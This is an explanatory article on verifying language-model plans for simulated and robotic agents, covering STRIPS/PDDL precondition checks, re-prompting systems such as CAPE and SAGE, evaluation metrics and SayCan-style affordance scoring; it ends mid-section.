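# Checking language-model plans against the preconditions and effects of actions in simulated and robotic environments

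## What makes a plan executable

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a plan is a sequence of actions that should take an agent to a goal. For most of the field's history, programmers wrote by hand what each action needs and changes, and a search program assembled the sequence. More recently, researchers have asked large language models for plans, because a model trained on vast amounts of text can break "make breakfast" into sensible steps without first being given a description of the kitchen. A robot or simulated character often cannot carry out these steps, even though they usually read well. A plan is executable when the agent can perform every step in order. One way to check this before the agent acts is to test each step against its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action can happen, and its effects, the facts that the action makes true or false.

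### How a model writes a plan, and how a step fails

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, gave a model one example task with its steps, then the name of a new task, and let it write the new task's steps one after another. If x₁, …, xₙ are the tokens of the plan, the probability the model gives to the plan is the product of the terms p(xⱼ | prompt, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁). These terms don't include the state of the environment, so the model can infer whether a fridge door is open, for example, only from the prompt and its own earlier steps.

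A step can fail in three ways. It can be malformed, as "I first walk to the bedroom" is in a simulator that expects "walk to" and a place. It can be well formed but name an action or object that the environment lacks, as "microwave the chocolate milk" does in an environment with no microwaving action. Or it can be one of the environment's allowed actions, but with preconditions that do not hold when it is proposed. "Grab milk" is an allowed action in a simulated kitchen, but it is impossible while the milk is behind a closed door. An applicable action is an allowed action whose preconditions all hold now. Papers differ in how they use the word "admissible". Huang and colleagues use it for any allowed action, while *PROGPROMPT* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) uses it for an applicable one.

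The third kind of failure became the most common as models improved. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) tested GPT-4o, then a leading model, on planning 100 household tasks in the BEHAVIOR simulator. Forty-seven of the plans did not execute. None of those was malformed, and one named something that did not exist. Thirty-six lacked a necessary step, nine had steps in the wrong order, and one applied an action to an object that does not support it (the benchmark's example is opening a shelf). Llama 3 70B, a weaker model of the time, still had trouble with vocabulary and form. In the VirtualHome simulator, 14.1% of its plans contained an invented name and 8.2% gave an action the wrong number of objects, while 9.2% lacked a necessary step.

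### The STRIPS rule

The standard way to write preconditions and effects is more than fifty years old. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved between locations and pushed boxes. In the simplified form that textbooks and most household checkers use, the symbolic state *s* is a set of facts, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. Each action *a* has three lists: its preconditions pre(*a*), the facts it makes true, add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, del(*a*). Two lines then do all the work:

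- *a* is applicable in *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*
- the next state is *s*′ = (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

To push a box from *m* to *n*, for instance, the robot and the box must both be at *m*. The action deletes both facts and adds that the robot and the box are at *n*. Fikes and Nilsson's test was more general than a subset check because their preconditions were logical formulas, which a theorem prover had to derive from the program's full set of statements about the world.

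The second line also carries over every fact that the action does not delete. In an earlier technical note on *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explained that they wanted this because a previous system by Cordell Green needed an explicit axiom for each thing an action left unchanged, such as the position of every box while the robot moved around. This is one form of the frame problem. In STRIPS, an action lists only what changes, and all other facts stay the same. This saves a great deal of work, but the resulting state is wrong whenever an action has an unlisted side effect.

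The full set of preconditions and effects for every action in an environment is its action model. Researchers mostly write action models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and seven colleagues set out in a 1998 technical report. A rule for taking something out of a container might read:

```
(:action grab
  :parameters (?m - movable ?c - container)
  :precondition (and (near ?c) (in ?m ?c) (open ?c) (hand-empty))
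  :effect (and (holding ?m)
               (not (in ?m ?c)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

The lines with "not" are the delete list. PDDL also supports preconditions that require a fact to be false, types for objects, and effects that occur only under certain conditions. The household action file in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) declares all three features.

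### Fetching the milk

Suppose the agent stands at a kitchen counter with its one hand free, and the task is to bring the milk to the table. The starting state is

*s*₀ = {near(counter), closed(fridge), in(milk, fridge), hand-empty}

and the model writes four steps: walk to the fridge, grab the milk, walk to the table, put the milk on the table. A step check tests one proposed step against its preconditions and, if the step passes, updates the symbolic state with its effects. Walking from the counter requires near(counter), which is in *s*₀. The check deletes that fact and adds near(fridge), which gives

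*s*₁ = {near(fridge), closed(fridge), in(milk, fridge), hand-empty}.

Grabbing the milk requires near(fridge), in(milk, fridge), hand-empty and open(fridge). Only the first three are in *s*₁, so the subset test fails and the state remains *s*₁. If the agent skipped this step and continued, the walk to the table would pass, but the final step would also fail because "put" requires holding(milk) and the agent would be holding nothing.

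One extra step repairs the plan.

| Step | Preconditions | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk to fridge | near(counter) | near(counter) | near(fridge) |
| open fridge | near(fridge), closed(fridge), hand-empty | closed(fridge) | open(fridge) |
| grab milk | near(fridge), in(milk, fridge), open(fridge), hand-empty | in(milk, fridge), hand-empty | holding(milk) |
| walk to table | near(fridge) | near(fridge) | near(table) |
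| put milk on table | near(table), holding(milk) | holding(milk) | on(milk, table), hand-empty |

The final state is {near(table), open(fridge), on(milk, table), hand-empty}. Every step was applicable, and the milk is on the table. The fridge is still open because no step closed it, and under the rule a fact stays true until a step removes it.

Li and colleagues wrote a program that diagnoses such failures automatically. It first checks whether the object permits the action, then whether the intended effect already holds, which would make the action an additional step (such as opening an open fridge), and then whether the preconditions hold. If a precondition does not hold, the program searches the earlier states. In the milk plan the fridge was never open, so the error is a missing step. If the plan had included opening the fridge and then closing it before reaching for the milk, the same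 unmet precondition would count as a wrong order.

Whether a plan is executable depends on the action model used to check it. Huang and colleagues illustrate a good plan with "open fridge", "grab milk", "close fridge". The VirtualHome rules in *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) let a character close a door while holding milk. In BEHAVIOR's *symbolic_semantic_action_primitives*, a library of ready-made actions for that simulator, the robot cannot open or close anything while holding an object, so the third step fails. The *Structured Self-Consistency* rule for "grab" requires only that the object be grabbable and the character next to it, so a checker with that rule alone would let the character take milk out of a closed fridge. In *ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark for planning from images, an object must be within reach before the agent can grasp it, and walking to a container brings its contents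 within reach only if the container is open. That checker would catch a plan that skips opening the fridge, but it would report that the milk is out of reach, which is a vaguer hint than "the fridge is closed" for a model that has to fix the step.

### Predicted effects and observed effects

Effects (many papers call them postconditions) have two uses. In the trace above, they are predictions. The checker added open(fridge) to its list so that it could check the next step, although no fridge had been opened. Nilsson and Fikes already distinguished the operator, which changes the program's model of the world during planning, from the routine that moves the robot.

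The other use comes after the action, when the system compares the state of the world or simulator with what the action model predicted. In the BEHAVIOR library, the "open" action first raises a precondition error if the robot's hand is full or the object cannot open. Otherwise, it sets the object to open, lets the scene settle, and reads the object's state again. If the object is not open, the code raises a postcondition error and suggests another try. Grasping has separate postcondition errors for an empty hand and a hand that holds the wrong object. The library includes these checks even though it skips the physics of movement and places objects directly where they should end up.

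Predicting an action's effects is not enough to detect when the action fails even though its preconditions hold. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026) includes a run in which the test deliberately makes GPT-5.5's attempt to grab a blue pen fail, although all the preconditions held. A checker that relied on predicted effects would have recorded the pen as held and approved the next step, putting it in the pencil box. GPT-5.5 was told of the failure, issued the benchmark's "recover" command, grabbed the pen on a second attempt, and then moved on.

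Huang and colleagues' definition of executability requires that a step violate neither its preconditions nor its postconditions. In a simulator that applies its own rules without error, checking postconditions finds few violations because an action's effects always occur. Those effects matter because they permit or rule out later actions.

### What the percentages measure

Executability measures how far a plan can run without violating a precondition, and papers count it in two ways. Huang and colleagues count whole plans that can run. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system that returns failed steps to the model, does the same. Singh and colleagues instead count the fraction of individual actions that can run. The faulty milk plan, in which two of the four steps pass, scores zero by the first method and 50% by the second.

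The percentage of plans that are executable and the percentage of steps that are executable are not comparable, and no simple formula converts one into the other. Raman and colleagues report both for Huang and colleagues' method in VirtualHome, where 72.52% of plans and 87.72% of steps were executable. If steps failed independently at that rate, only about 39% of plans would be fully executable, since a plan has about seven steps. The failures must therefore be concentrated in the same plans, as when a closed fridge causes both the grab and the subsequent put to fail. The order reverses for the version of CAPE that shows the model three worked corrections and tells it the cause of each error, with 98.57% of plans and 92.29% of steps executable. This cannot happen if both figures describe the same finished plans, because a fully executable plan contributes 100% to the step average. Presumably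 the step figure also includes failed proposals that the system later replaced.

Raman and colleagues compare the share of CAPE's plans that are fully executable with the 90% executability of Singh and colleagues, which is a share of steps. Counting whole plans is stricter for a given set of plans, so this comparison probably makes CAPE look worse than it is. They also cite a 72% "graph similarity" for Singh and colleagues' system, but that comparison makes CAPE look better because the measures differ. The 72% is the share of required changes that a plan achieved, while CAPE's graph similarity compares object states in general at the end of the task, including many that no plan would change. In VirtualHome, CAPE's measure stays between 94% and 97% for every method, while the share of plans that human judges accepted ranges from 23% to 50%.

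Correctness is the share of plans that accomplish their task. Huang and colleagues asked ten people per task whether the plan did so, and even human-written plans got a yes only 70% of the time, partly because VirtualHome lacks some of the actions that people would want. Raman and colleagues used five judges and showed them each plan only up to the step where it stopped being executable. A plan that fails halfway can therefore be rated less correct in their study than in the earlier one.

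A program can measure goal success instead by comparing the final state with a list of required facts. Singh and colleagues count only the facts that changed in a demonstration of the task. If the person demonstrating the milk task closed the fridge afterwards, the door was closed at both the start and the end, so leaving it open does not lower a plan's score. If the list did include closed(fridge), the faulty plan and the repaired one would each satisfy one of two conditions. The faulty plan would satisfy closed(fridge) because it never touches the door.

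Current models still produce executable plans that miss their goals. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), a DeepSeek model had to clean a bar of soap and put it away. It cleaned the soap and placed it in the object named "Bathtub". The simulator accepted the placement, but the task required "BathtubBasin", and the run ended with one of three goal conditions met. Gemini 3.8 made the same mistake, then picked the soap up again, moved it to the basin and met all three.

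The last common measure is overlap with a human-written plan. The longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest list of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed, and the score is its length divided by the length of the longer plan. The faulty milk plan shares four steps out of five with the repaired one and scores 0.8, although carrying it out would not get the milk. Huang and colleagues found that two people's plans for the same task scored at most 0.489, so a low score may only mean that the model's plan takes a different approach.

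### The test environments

Most of the evidence comes from a few simulated homes. *VirtualHome* (2018) collected household activities from crowd workers, turned them into short programs, and introduced a simulator that runs them. The simulator has seven scenes, each a graph with a node for every object and links for relations such as one thing being inside another. A step looks like "[Grab] <glass> (1)", and Huang and colleagues counted 47,522 allowed combinations of action and object. *VirtualHome* inferred each program's preconditions by rule instead of asking people for them, then arranged the scene to match. For example, if a program begins by opening the fridge, the fridge must start closed. Human-written programs therefore run in homes set up to suit them, an advantage that a model's plan for the same task may lack. In *Watch-And-Help*, which builds on *VirtualHome*, an agent watches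 a household task once and then helps a partner do it in another home.

AI2-THOR is a three-dimensional simulator in which each object has properties such as "openable" and a record of its current state. Some of its conditions are geometric and hard to express as a list of facts. According to AI2-THOR's *object state changes*, a door can be 75% open, and an object must be close by and in the agent's view before the agent can open it, unless the programmer overrides this rule. Picking up an object fails if the object would then overlap with its surroundings, according to AI2-THOR's *interactive physics*. ALFRED is a set of instruction-following tasks in AI2-THOR. ALFWorld turns household tasks from ALFRED into text games, where the agent reads a description of the room and types commands.

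BEHAVIOR has longer tasks and stricter goals, including some that apply to every object of a kind. The Embodied Agent Interface is a benchmark built on top of VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Li and colleagues used it to test 18 models on 338 VirtualHome tasks, averaging about nine steps, and 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, averaging about fifteen. The benchmark requires models to write the preconditions and effects of actions as well as plans.

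### Five ways to handle an infeasible step

Researchers disagree about how to keep a model from sending an agent to grab milk from a closed fridge. One approach, called re-prompting, is to let the model write the step, check it, and send it back for a replacement, with or without an explanation of why it failed. Another is to score candidate actions by combining the model's preference with an affordance score, which estimates how likely each action is to succeed at that moment, so that "open fridge" can outrank "grab milk". Constrained decoding removes or reweights the model's next-token choices so that the infeasible step is never written. A fourth approach uses the model only to translate the request into a formal goal. A classical planner, a program that searches through an action model for a sequence that reaches the goal, then chooses and orders the steps. Others would trust the model,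 arguing that a capable enough one will open the fridge without being told and that hand-written rules introduce their own errors.

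## The case for checking each step and asking the model to repair it

Supporters of re-prompting want to combine a language model's common sense with an outside program that checks each step against a set of rules. The model has learned where people keep milk and what they usually want when they ask for breakfast, while the program can establish that the fridge in front of the robot is closed. When a step breaks a rule, the program reports the violation so that the model can revise the plan.

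In *Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting*, the 2022 workshop paper that became CAPE, Raman, Cohen and colleagues presented checking and repairing each step as a middle course between two kinds of planner. A planner that writes the whole plan without consulting the environment needs few resources, but its plans often don't run. A planner that takes in sensor data as it goes needs more. Precondition errors are an easy form of feedback to obtain, because a system that rejects an action already has the error. In the final version of 2024, Raman and colleagues add that the rules take little extra work, because robots programmed in the PDDL tradition come with preconditions for each skill, and one rule for "grab" covers every object. The model is not given the rules or the list of skills, so it has to infer how the environment works from the error messages and its own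 earlier steps.

### CAPE's repair loop

CAPE first finds the most similar task in a set of demonstrations and puts it, with its plan, at the top of the prompt. The model then writes one step in ordinary English. A second, smaller language model converts that sentence into a vector and picks the allowed action whose vector is closest to it. The program tests this action's preconditions against the current state of the environment. If they hold, the action joins the plan and the model writes the next step. If they don't, the program writes an error message under the failed step, followed by "A correct step would be to", and the model finishes the sentence.

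In one of the workshop paper's examples, an agent has to put away groceries. The model has the agent go to the fridge and open it, then generates a step to put the groceries in, but the agent isn't holding any. After the error message, the model generates "walk to groceries" and "grab groceries". Its next step, "put groceries in folder", fails, presumably because "folder" is a bad match for "fridge". The model then has the agent walk to the pantry and put the groceries there. Raman and colleagues compare this with resampling, which gives the model no error message and tries its next-best candidates until one runs. The resampled plan ends with "find food" and "grab food". Both steps are executable, but they leave the agent at the open fridge, holding the food.

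CAPE's error message comes in three levels of detail. The first is only "Task Failed". The second names the action and the object, as in "I cannot grab milk", and the third adds the violated precondition. A robot that can only detect failure can produce the first two, since the language model supplied the action and the object, but the third needs an action model. CAPE can also show the language model three worked examples of errors and their corrections, which it inserts only when a step needs repair.

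### What the error message contributes

Raman and colleagues tested these variants on 100 household tasks in each of seven VirtualHome scenes, using OpenAI's davinci-instruct models, which are now several generations old. The last column below is calculated from their counts of resolved and unresolved errors. An error counts as resolved if the plan advances at least one step before the next error.

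| What happens after a failed step | Executable plans | Correct | Corrections per plan | Errors resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, no message | 76.43% | 38.89% | 7.67 | 4% |
| "Task Failed" | 97.57% | 41.11% | 1.08 | 26% |
| Action and object | 97.86% | 42.22% | 0.93 | 33% |
| Cause | 98.29% | 42.59% | 0.72 | 42% |
| Cause, new scoring | 98.57% | 48.52% | 1.31 | 39% |
| Cause, three examples | 98.57% | 47.04% | 0.89 | 64% |
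| Cause, three examples, new scoring | 96.29% | 49.63% | 1.82 | 37% |

The message "Task Failed", which gives the model no reason for the failure, raises the share of executable plans by 21 percentage points over resampling. Naming the cause adds less than one more point. The workshop paper had already found something similar on 88 tasks, where correctness stayed between 20% and 21% whichever message the model received. Asking the model again and showing it the failed step seems to have been enough to make most plans executable.

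Giving the model the reason for an error has more effect on how many failed attempts it makes. Leaving aside the variants with the new scoring, unresolved errors across the 700 plans fell from 553 when the message was only "Task Failed" to 436 when it named the action and object, 292 when it gave the cause, and 225 when it gave the cause and three examples. Resampling produced 5,168, but that count isn't directly comparable, because resampling only moves to the next candidate on a list, while re-prompting makes a new call to the model. Among the re-prompting variants, naming the cause roughly halved the number of wasted calls compared with "Task Failed". This is better evidence than the correctness scores that a specific error message helps the model identify what to fix.

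Part of the improvement in correctness has a different source. The "new scoring" in the table concerns the choice of action, and has nothing to do with errors. Let *C* be the cosine similarity between the model's sentence and an allowed action, and *P* the average log-probability of the sentence's tokens. The older formula, from Huang and colleagues, adds the two as *C* + *βP*, where *β* is a fixed weight. Since *P* has no lower limit, either term can swamp the other. CAPE's alternative is ½(*C* + 1) · *e*^*P*, a product of two numbers between 0 and 1, which is high only when the sentence is both likely and close to an allowed action. With the same error message, the switch raises correctness from 42.59% to 48.52%, four times the difference between the least and most detailed messages. The best variant therefore differs from resampling in its messages, its worked examples and its scoring,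 and only some of the gap between 38.89% and 49.63% can come from feedback. (SayCan, a system that scores actions by feasibility, reached 28.89% in the same test.)

The correctness scores are also based on much less data. The five judges rated plans for only half of the tasks, and every published VirtualHome percentage is a multiple of 1/270, which suggests 54 plans with five votes each. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.45 for resampling and 0.39 for the best variant. With so few plans and this much disagreement, each score has a standard error of roughly five percentage points. The differences among the three messages are far too small to interpret. The gap of almost eleven points between resampling and the best variant suggests a real difference, but a repeat of the study could find a considerably smaller one.

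### Which errors the model can fix

Raman and colleagues sorted VirtualHome's 22 types of precondition error into four levels of difficulty. At the first level, the plan can continue without a repair, as when the model tries to open something that doesn't open. The second level takes one corrective step, such as turning to face an object. The third takes several. For example, an agent told that it isn't holding the pot may have to put something else down, walk to the pot and pick it up. The fourth requires planning ahead and often has several possible solutions, as when a table has too many things on it. Most errors in the experiment, resolved or not, were at the third level. In plans from Huang and colleagues' method, which gets no feedback, "agent is not holding" some object made up 51% of the errors.

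More detailed messages helped at the first three levels, most sharply at the second. Grabbing milk from a closed fridge is a fourth-level error. VirtualHome reports only that the milk is inside another closed object, so the model has to work out which object, open it, and return to the milk. This is the standard example for the approach, yet CAPE classes it among the hardest errors. A checker that reported "the fridge is closed" would presumably make the error easier to repair, so the difficulty depends partly on how the message is worded.

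Resolving an error also doesn't guarantee that the plan achieves its goal. In one published plan for boiling water, the model turns on the stove and tries to put the pot on it. This causes an error because the agent doesn't have the pot, so the model writes "find pot". That step runs, but the plan ends there, with the stove on and the pot not on it. The count of resolved errors can also understate how well the model responds. In a plan for listening to music, the agent is sitting on the couch when the model looks for the television. The first error is that the agent isn't near it, so the model writes "walk to TV". This causes a second error because the agent is sitting, and the model writes "stand up". By the study's definition, the first error went unresolved, although both responses were reasonable given the error messages.

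### The test on a one-armed robot

The same researchers ran six tasks in a lab and a kitchen on Spot, Boston Dynamics' one-armed, four-legged robot. The robot had 14 skills, and each room had about nine objects. Telling the model the cause of a failure helped much more here. All plans were executable when the message gave the cause, compared with 75% for either of the two vaguer messages or for resampling. Correctness was 13.33% with resampling, 18.33% with "Task Failed", 31.67% with the cause, and 50.00% with examples and the new scoring.

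A one-armed robot can fail for reasons that are hard to guess. While preparing for a run, Spot could not pick up an energy drink because it was already holding a cap. A model told only "I cannot pick up energy drink" might try walking closer or looking for another drink. When the model was told about the cap, it proposed putting the cap on the door, was then told that Spot wasn't near the door, and sent Spot there first. This is close to what supporters of re-prompting have in mind. Explaining the error may have made so little difference to executability in VirtualHome because a character there has two hands and many more actions to fall back on.

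Each method had only twelve plans, however, so 75% means nine plans. Agreement between raters was barely above chance for the best variant (kappa 0.12). Agreement was highest for resampling (0.71), because the raters agreed that those plans failed. The study also assumes that a skill works whenever its preconditions hold, which leaves out dropped objects and missed grasps.

### Plans that contain their own checks

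CAPE waits for a step to fail before it asks for a repair. In ProgPrompt, Singh and colleagues had the model write the checks and the repairs in advance. The prompt looks like the beginning of a Python program. It imports the available actions, lists the objects in the room, and shows a few finished plans as functions, and the model completes a function for the new task. In this notation, the milk would come out of the fridge like this:

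```
# take out the milk
assert('close' to 'fridge')
    else: find('fridge')
assert('fridge' is 'opened')
    else: open('fridge')
grab('milk')
```

If an assertion holds, the program moves on; otherwise, it carries out the action after "else" without requesting another plan. In VirtualHome, the system retrieved the facts about the relevant object from the simulator and asked a language model whether the assertion was true. The model therefore both wrote and judged the preconditions, and only the facts came from the simulator. This gives a weaker guarantee than a rule-based check, because the program will skip the repair if the model misreads "closed".

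Assertions raised the success rate from 0.28 to 0.34 with GPT-3. In a test of ten tasks with five runs each, that is an increase from 14 to 17 successful runs out of 50, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The share of goal conditions met rose more clearly, from 0.56 to 0.65. The share of executable actions barely changed (0.82 to 0.84), although one might expect assertions to improve it most, and in plans without comments it was slightly lower with assertions than without. Comments such as "take out the milk" had a much larger effect on executability, which fell from 0.84 to 0.65 when the comments were removed and the assertions kept.

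A likely reason is that assertions protect only the steps for which the model writes them. Singh and colleagues describe plans in which the agent finds an object in a cabinet and reaches for it without checking that the cabinet is open. A model that omits the step of opening the fridge may well also omit the assertion that it is open. They left assertions out of the plans for their physical robot arm because the setup could not track the state of the table reliably enough to test them.

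### Repairing as little as possible

Some errors can be repaired without a language model. *Dobby* (Stark, Chun and colleagues, 2023) describes a service robot of the same name that runs on GPT-4. Each of the robot's actions has preconditions and effects in the STRIPS style. When a plan fails the check, a short program goes down the list of remaining steps, takes the first applicable one, updates the state and starts again from the top. It asks the model again only when a step matches no known action. In the paper's example, GPT-4's plan has the robot pick up an apple and then a Coke before delivering either, although it can hold only one thing. The program moves the apple's delivery ahead of picking up the Coke.

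Reordering is fast and takes little computation, but it cannot add a step. Most of the failed GPT-4o plans in Li and colleagues' BEHAVIOR test lacked a step, so reordering could not have repaired them. Reordering also depends heavily on the action model. In the corrected plan, the robot finds the Coke, takes the apple to the user, and then picks up the Coke, which works only if "pick up" includes the trip back. Stark and colleagues evaluated the robot as a conversational tour guide and didn't measure how often the reordering succeeded.

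A more recent system goes back to the model but limits what it may rewrite. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a checker of about 250 lines of Python that makes no model calls. Its symbolic state has five entries: where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open, and what is switched on. The checker tests the steps in order, stops at the first failure, and records the position, the action and the reason. Some of its rules are:

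- "Pick" requires that the robot has found something and is holding nothing.
- "Place" requires that it is holding something and has arrived at the target.
- "Open", "Close", "TurnOn" and "TurnOff" require that it has found that particular object.
- "PutIn" requires that the container is open.

None of these four would stop a robot from trying to take milk out of a closed fridge. The full set presumably would, since SAGE's own example is a planner that tries to pick up a potato before opening the fridge.

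Each rejection comes with a reason from a fixed list, such as "no find before pick", which the program turns into a short message. Bui and colleagues prefer this to free-form criticism because a rule always produces the same reason for the same mistake. SAGE prompts the model to split a task into two to five sub-goals and then write the steps for each. The checker tests each group of steps before the model writes the next, and sends a rejected group back with the reason.

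If a step fails during execution, SAGE keeps the sub-goals it has completed and those it has not yet started. It works out the current state by running the completed steps through the checker, then asks the model for new steps to finish only the failed sub-goal. It checks these steps and allows one revision, so a repair takes at most two model calls. SAGE does not recheck the later sub-goals after a repair, so a repair that left the milk in the robot's hand could make a later step fail because it needs the hand free. The check that SAGE runs before each action would have to catch that problem.

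### How much the SAGE check adds

Bui and colleagues added the checker to four planners in AI2-THOR and measured the share of steps that the simulator accepted. This is a good measure because AI2-THOR doesn't use the checker's rules, and a planner that revises its steps until they pass those rules will score well by them. Over 38 tasks and four open-weight models, the checker blocked 206 actions. The share of accepted steps rose by 0.107 for a planner that writes its plan in one go (p < 0.0001). The gains for the other three planners were not statistically significant. They were 0.081 for one that reasons step by step first (p = 0.09), 0.041 for one that splits the task into sub-goals, and 0.016 for SAGE's own planner, which already checks its steps while planning. Small models gained the most.

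Precondition errors seem to have caused only a small part of the failures. In a related test on the same tasks with five models, the simulator accepted only 60% of the one-shot planner's steps, but the failure rate from precondition violations was just 4.5%. SAGE cut that rate to 0.27%, and the simulator accepted 71% of its steps. Many of the remaining failures came from steps that named an object wrongly or referred to one that wasn't there. Checking that the fridge is open doesn't help a robot find a "milk bottle" if the scene uses a different name for that object. The rise of 0.107 for the one-shot planner is larger than the 4.5% rate would suggest, so part of it probably comes from later steps that no longer fail because of an earlier error, or from the second chance the model gets when it rewrites a sub-goal.

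The evidence that repairing plans saves model calls is stronger. Bui and colleagues caused one failure in the middle of each task and tested whether several systems could recover. All of them did every time, but SAGE needed 1.18 model calls on average, while systems that replan the whole task needed between 2.87 and 3.71. SAGE's check took a median of 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a small computer that a robot could carry, while the model takes several seconds to write a plan. However, with its sub-goals and revisions, SAGE uses about seven times as many tokens overall as asking for a plan once.

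### A second language model as the checker

Someone has to write the rules for this kind of checker, or a program has to learn them from recorded attempts. A language model used as the critic needs no such rules. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), one model judges a sequence of household actions and a second revises it. The judge marks steps to remove and places where a step is missing, with a reason for each. The loop ends when the judge finds no more problems or after five rounds.

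The test used 100 episodes from TEACh, a collection of household tasks that people carried out in a simulator. The sequences are therefore human demonstrations, including detours, rather than plans by a language model. Recall is the share of real errors that a judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. In a single pass, OpenAI's o4-mini had a recall of 80% and a precision of 93%, while DeepSeek-R1 had 68% and 100%. A rule-based baseline had 22% and 71%. With repeated rounds, Gemini 2.5 in both roles reached 89% and 99%.

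Most of the errors here are not the kind that rules are meant to catch, so this result is weaker evidence against rules than it looks. Typical errors are a person picking up a remote control in the middle of cooking, or switching a microwave off before it was ever on. Picking up the remote control breaks no precondition, so a step check would correctly allow it. Only a critic with some knowledge of cooking can tell that the step is pointless. The judge, however, is given the goal and the list of actions but not the scene, so it cannot tell whether the fridge was already open when the task began.

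The judges also sometimes flagged necessary preparation as redundant, a mistake that a step check would catch. If a judge deletes "open fridge" from a good plan, the plan can no longer be executed, and nothing in the loop tests for that. Although 96.5% of sequences converged within three rounds, this only means that the judge stopped flagging problems, and the resulting plan might still not run. Since a rule-based check takes almost no computation, it would make sense to run one after every revision that a critic suggests.

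### A possible step can still be a useless one

A step check doesn't show whether an action brings the goal closer, and in some tasks judging that is the harder part. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, tested this with 102 puzzles from Blocksworld, where a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model, a simulator in which it could take one action at a time, see the resulting state, ask which actions were applicable, and start over. For comparison, the same model wrote complete plans. A validator rejected the faulty ones without explanation, and the model tried again from scratch. Both methods had 180 seconds per puzzle.

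The model solved 66.7% of the puzzles with the simulator and 63.7% without it. This is a difference of three puzzles, from a single run of each method, and each solution with the simulator used 5.7 times as many tokens. On six puzzles, the model with the simulator stopped early and labeled the problem unsolvable, but the model without the simulator solved four of them.

Göbel and colleagues explain the result by comparing it with programming, where a model can learn from a failed test that its code is wrong and often where. Confirmation that a block has moved provides no such information, so the model has to judge its own progress, which it can do badly, as the early exits show. They suggest including an estimate of the distance to the goal in each reply, but have not tried it.

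Their comparison is weaker evidence against re-prompting than it may seem, because it compares two ways of using a checker. The method without the simulator still had an outside check on whole plans and could retry as often as time allowed. Household plans also tend to fail differently from Blocksworld plans. When a robot can't take the milk because the fridge is closed, the violated precondition points almost directly to the next step. In Blocksworld, a planner can make legal moves indefinitely without getting closer to the goal. Feedback on single steps should help most when a plan is roughly right but missing a step, and the household results are consistent with that.

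### When the error message makes repetition more likely

All of this assumes that a model which reads about a failure becomes less likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether it does, using six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Let *C* be the prompt before a failed action *a*, and let *o* be the error message. The "corrective gain" is

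*G* = log π(*a* | *C*) − log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*),

where π is the probability that the model gives to writing the action. If the message works as intended, the action becomes less likely and *G* is positive. It was negative for every model, both when they called software tools and when they repaired Python programs. On average, each token of the failed action became about 2.8 times as likely in terms of odds. When Gumaan compared four candidate actions, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

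To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message that acknowledged the action without mentioning success or failure. Most of the effect remained, and about 83% of it came from the presence of the failed action's text in the prompt, which the models tended to copy. An instruction not to repeat the action didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again was even worse, because the model then received the same prompt that had led to the mistake. Replacing the failed action with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect and stopped the models from repeating the call word for word.

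CAPE's prompt has the same form that caused the trouble, with the failed step written out in full above the error message. Raman and colleagues used far larger models, and the models' plans improved, so the effect evidently wasn't strong enough to make the method fail there. Gumaan's tests did not include household plans or any model above 1.7 billion parameters, and SAGE's smallest model had three billion. But small models are the ones that fit on a robot's own computer, and they need the check most. For them it would be safer to leave "grab milk" out of the prompt and report only that the last step failed because a container was closed.

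## The case for scoring actions by how feasible they are

A robot's chance of picking up a carton depends on the distance, the grip and any obstacles in front of the carton, but a step check only classes the action as feasible or infeasible. Supporters of affordance scoring treat feasibility as a probability, which a system can learn from a robot's past successes and failures. The planner considers this probability together with how useful the step would be. In principle, nobody has to write preconditions, and the planner picks a better step before the robot tries an infeasible one.

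### How SayCan chooses a step

The best-known system of this kind is SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. Its robot has a fixed library of skills, such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". Instead of writing a step, the language model gives each skill's description a probability of being the next line of the plan. A second model estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current situation. If *i* is the instruction, *s* the current state, *ℓ* the skill's description and *c* the event that the skill succeeds, the score is

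*p*(*ℓ* | *i*) · *p*(*c* | *s*, *ℓ*).

The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, the program adds that skill to the prompt, and the process repeats until "done" has the highest score. The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and that a successful skill makes progress with the probability the language model gave it. The second assumption is questionable because the model's probabilities also depend on wording. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelling, or "a" in place of "an", could distort them.

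Suppose the robot is standing in front of a closed fridge with the milk inside. With invented numbers, the choice among three skills might look like this:

| Skill | Language model | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the milk | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| open the fridge | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model gives picking up the milk the highest score, and going to the table has the highest feasibility score, but opening the fridge has the highest product of the two scores.

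The affordance scores come from reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is its probability of success. Reinforcement learning methods already estimate expected reward with a value function, so training also produces the affordance score.

### The robot results

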